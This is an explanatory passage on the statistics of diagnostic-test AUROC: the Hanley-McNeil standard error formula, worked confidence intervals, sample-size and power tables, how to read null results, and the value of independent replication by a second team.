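Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. If *A* is the true AUROC and the test includes *n*₁ patients and *n*₀ healthy people,

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

with *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ is the chance that two random patients both score higher than one healthy person, and *Q*₂ the chance that one patient scores higher than two healthy people. The formula needs them because the pairs overlap: one oddly high score among the healthy spoils every pair that includes that person.

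For an AUROC of 0.78 and 12 people per group, the formula's numerator is 0.172 + 0.340 + 0.827 = 1.339. Dividing by 144 and taking the square root gives an SE of 0.096, so the 95% interval is about ±0.19. With 13 people per group, it is ±0.18. The published interval for the Alzheimer's test on 25 people is about this wide. The formula is approximate for groups this small. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* reports that the formula agreed closely with a more detailed method on 40 datasets, and least well on two with only 8 and 16 positive cases.

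| People per group | 95% interval around 0.78 | Chance of missing a real AUROC of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±0.19 | 77% |
| 50 | ±0.09 | 25% |
| 150 | ±0.05 | under 1% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many people. A study with unequal groups also needs more people to reach the same precision as one with equal groups. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, planned for 41 patients of one type and 152 of another, with an expected AUROC of 0.75. By the same formula, about 108 people divided evenly would have given the same precision as those 193.

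The last column of the table shows why a null result from a small test does not refute a hypothesis. "Missing" means that the result is not significantly above 0.5 at the two-sided 5% level. Suppose a researcher thinks a signal is equally likely to have an AUROC of 0.65 or to be worthless. A null result with 12 people per group lowers the probability of a real signal from 50% to 44%. A null result with 150 per group lowers it to below 1%.

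Reporting the interval is more informative than calling a result "negative". With 12 per group, a measured AUROC of 0.52 has an interval of 0.28 to 0.76, which includes signals that would be useful to a doctor. With 150 per group, the interval is 0.45 to 0.59, so the researcher can reject a signal of 0.65 or better.

Showing that a readout beats a comparator can take far more people, because the difference may be small. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* how many people are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on an AUROC of 0.80 when both tests are run on the same people. An improvement to 0.90 takes 36 to 142 people per group, and an improvement to 0.82 takes 909 to 3,709. The lower figures apply when the two tests' scores are strongly correlated, because much of the chance variation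 in who joined the study then affects both tests equally and cancels out.

### What another team adds

A second test by the same team mainly reduces the role of chance, but two tests of a real effect can still disagree. If the true AUROC is 0.78, a test with 12 people per group is significant about 68% of the time, so two such tests both succeed about 46% of the time, and only one succeeds about 44% of the time. Combining the two estimates is better than counting one success and one failure.

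Another team also changes many background assumptions at once, including those about the instruments, sample handling and the analysts' habits. A claim that survives these changes is less likely to depend on any one of those assumptions. Testing a different kind of cell can help in a similar way. When Kendiukhov repeated the analysis in retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation, 0.75 to 0.66, so the earlier tie was specific to the first setting. Variability alone still beat both, at 0.87. But the same person ran both analyses, so an error in the shared method could have affected both.

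The second team should write its own code from the published wording of the claim. If it has to ask for the network, the claim was incomplete. It should also collect its own cases instead of reusing the first team's dataset.

If the second team gets a different answer, Duhem's problem returns, with more possible causes than before. For a blood test, the teams could exchange some samples. If both laboratories get the same values from the same tubes, their instruments agree, and the teams can look for the cause in the patients, in how each hospital collected the blood, or in the analysis.
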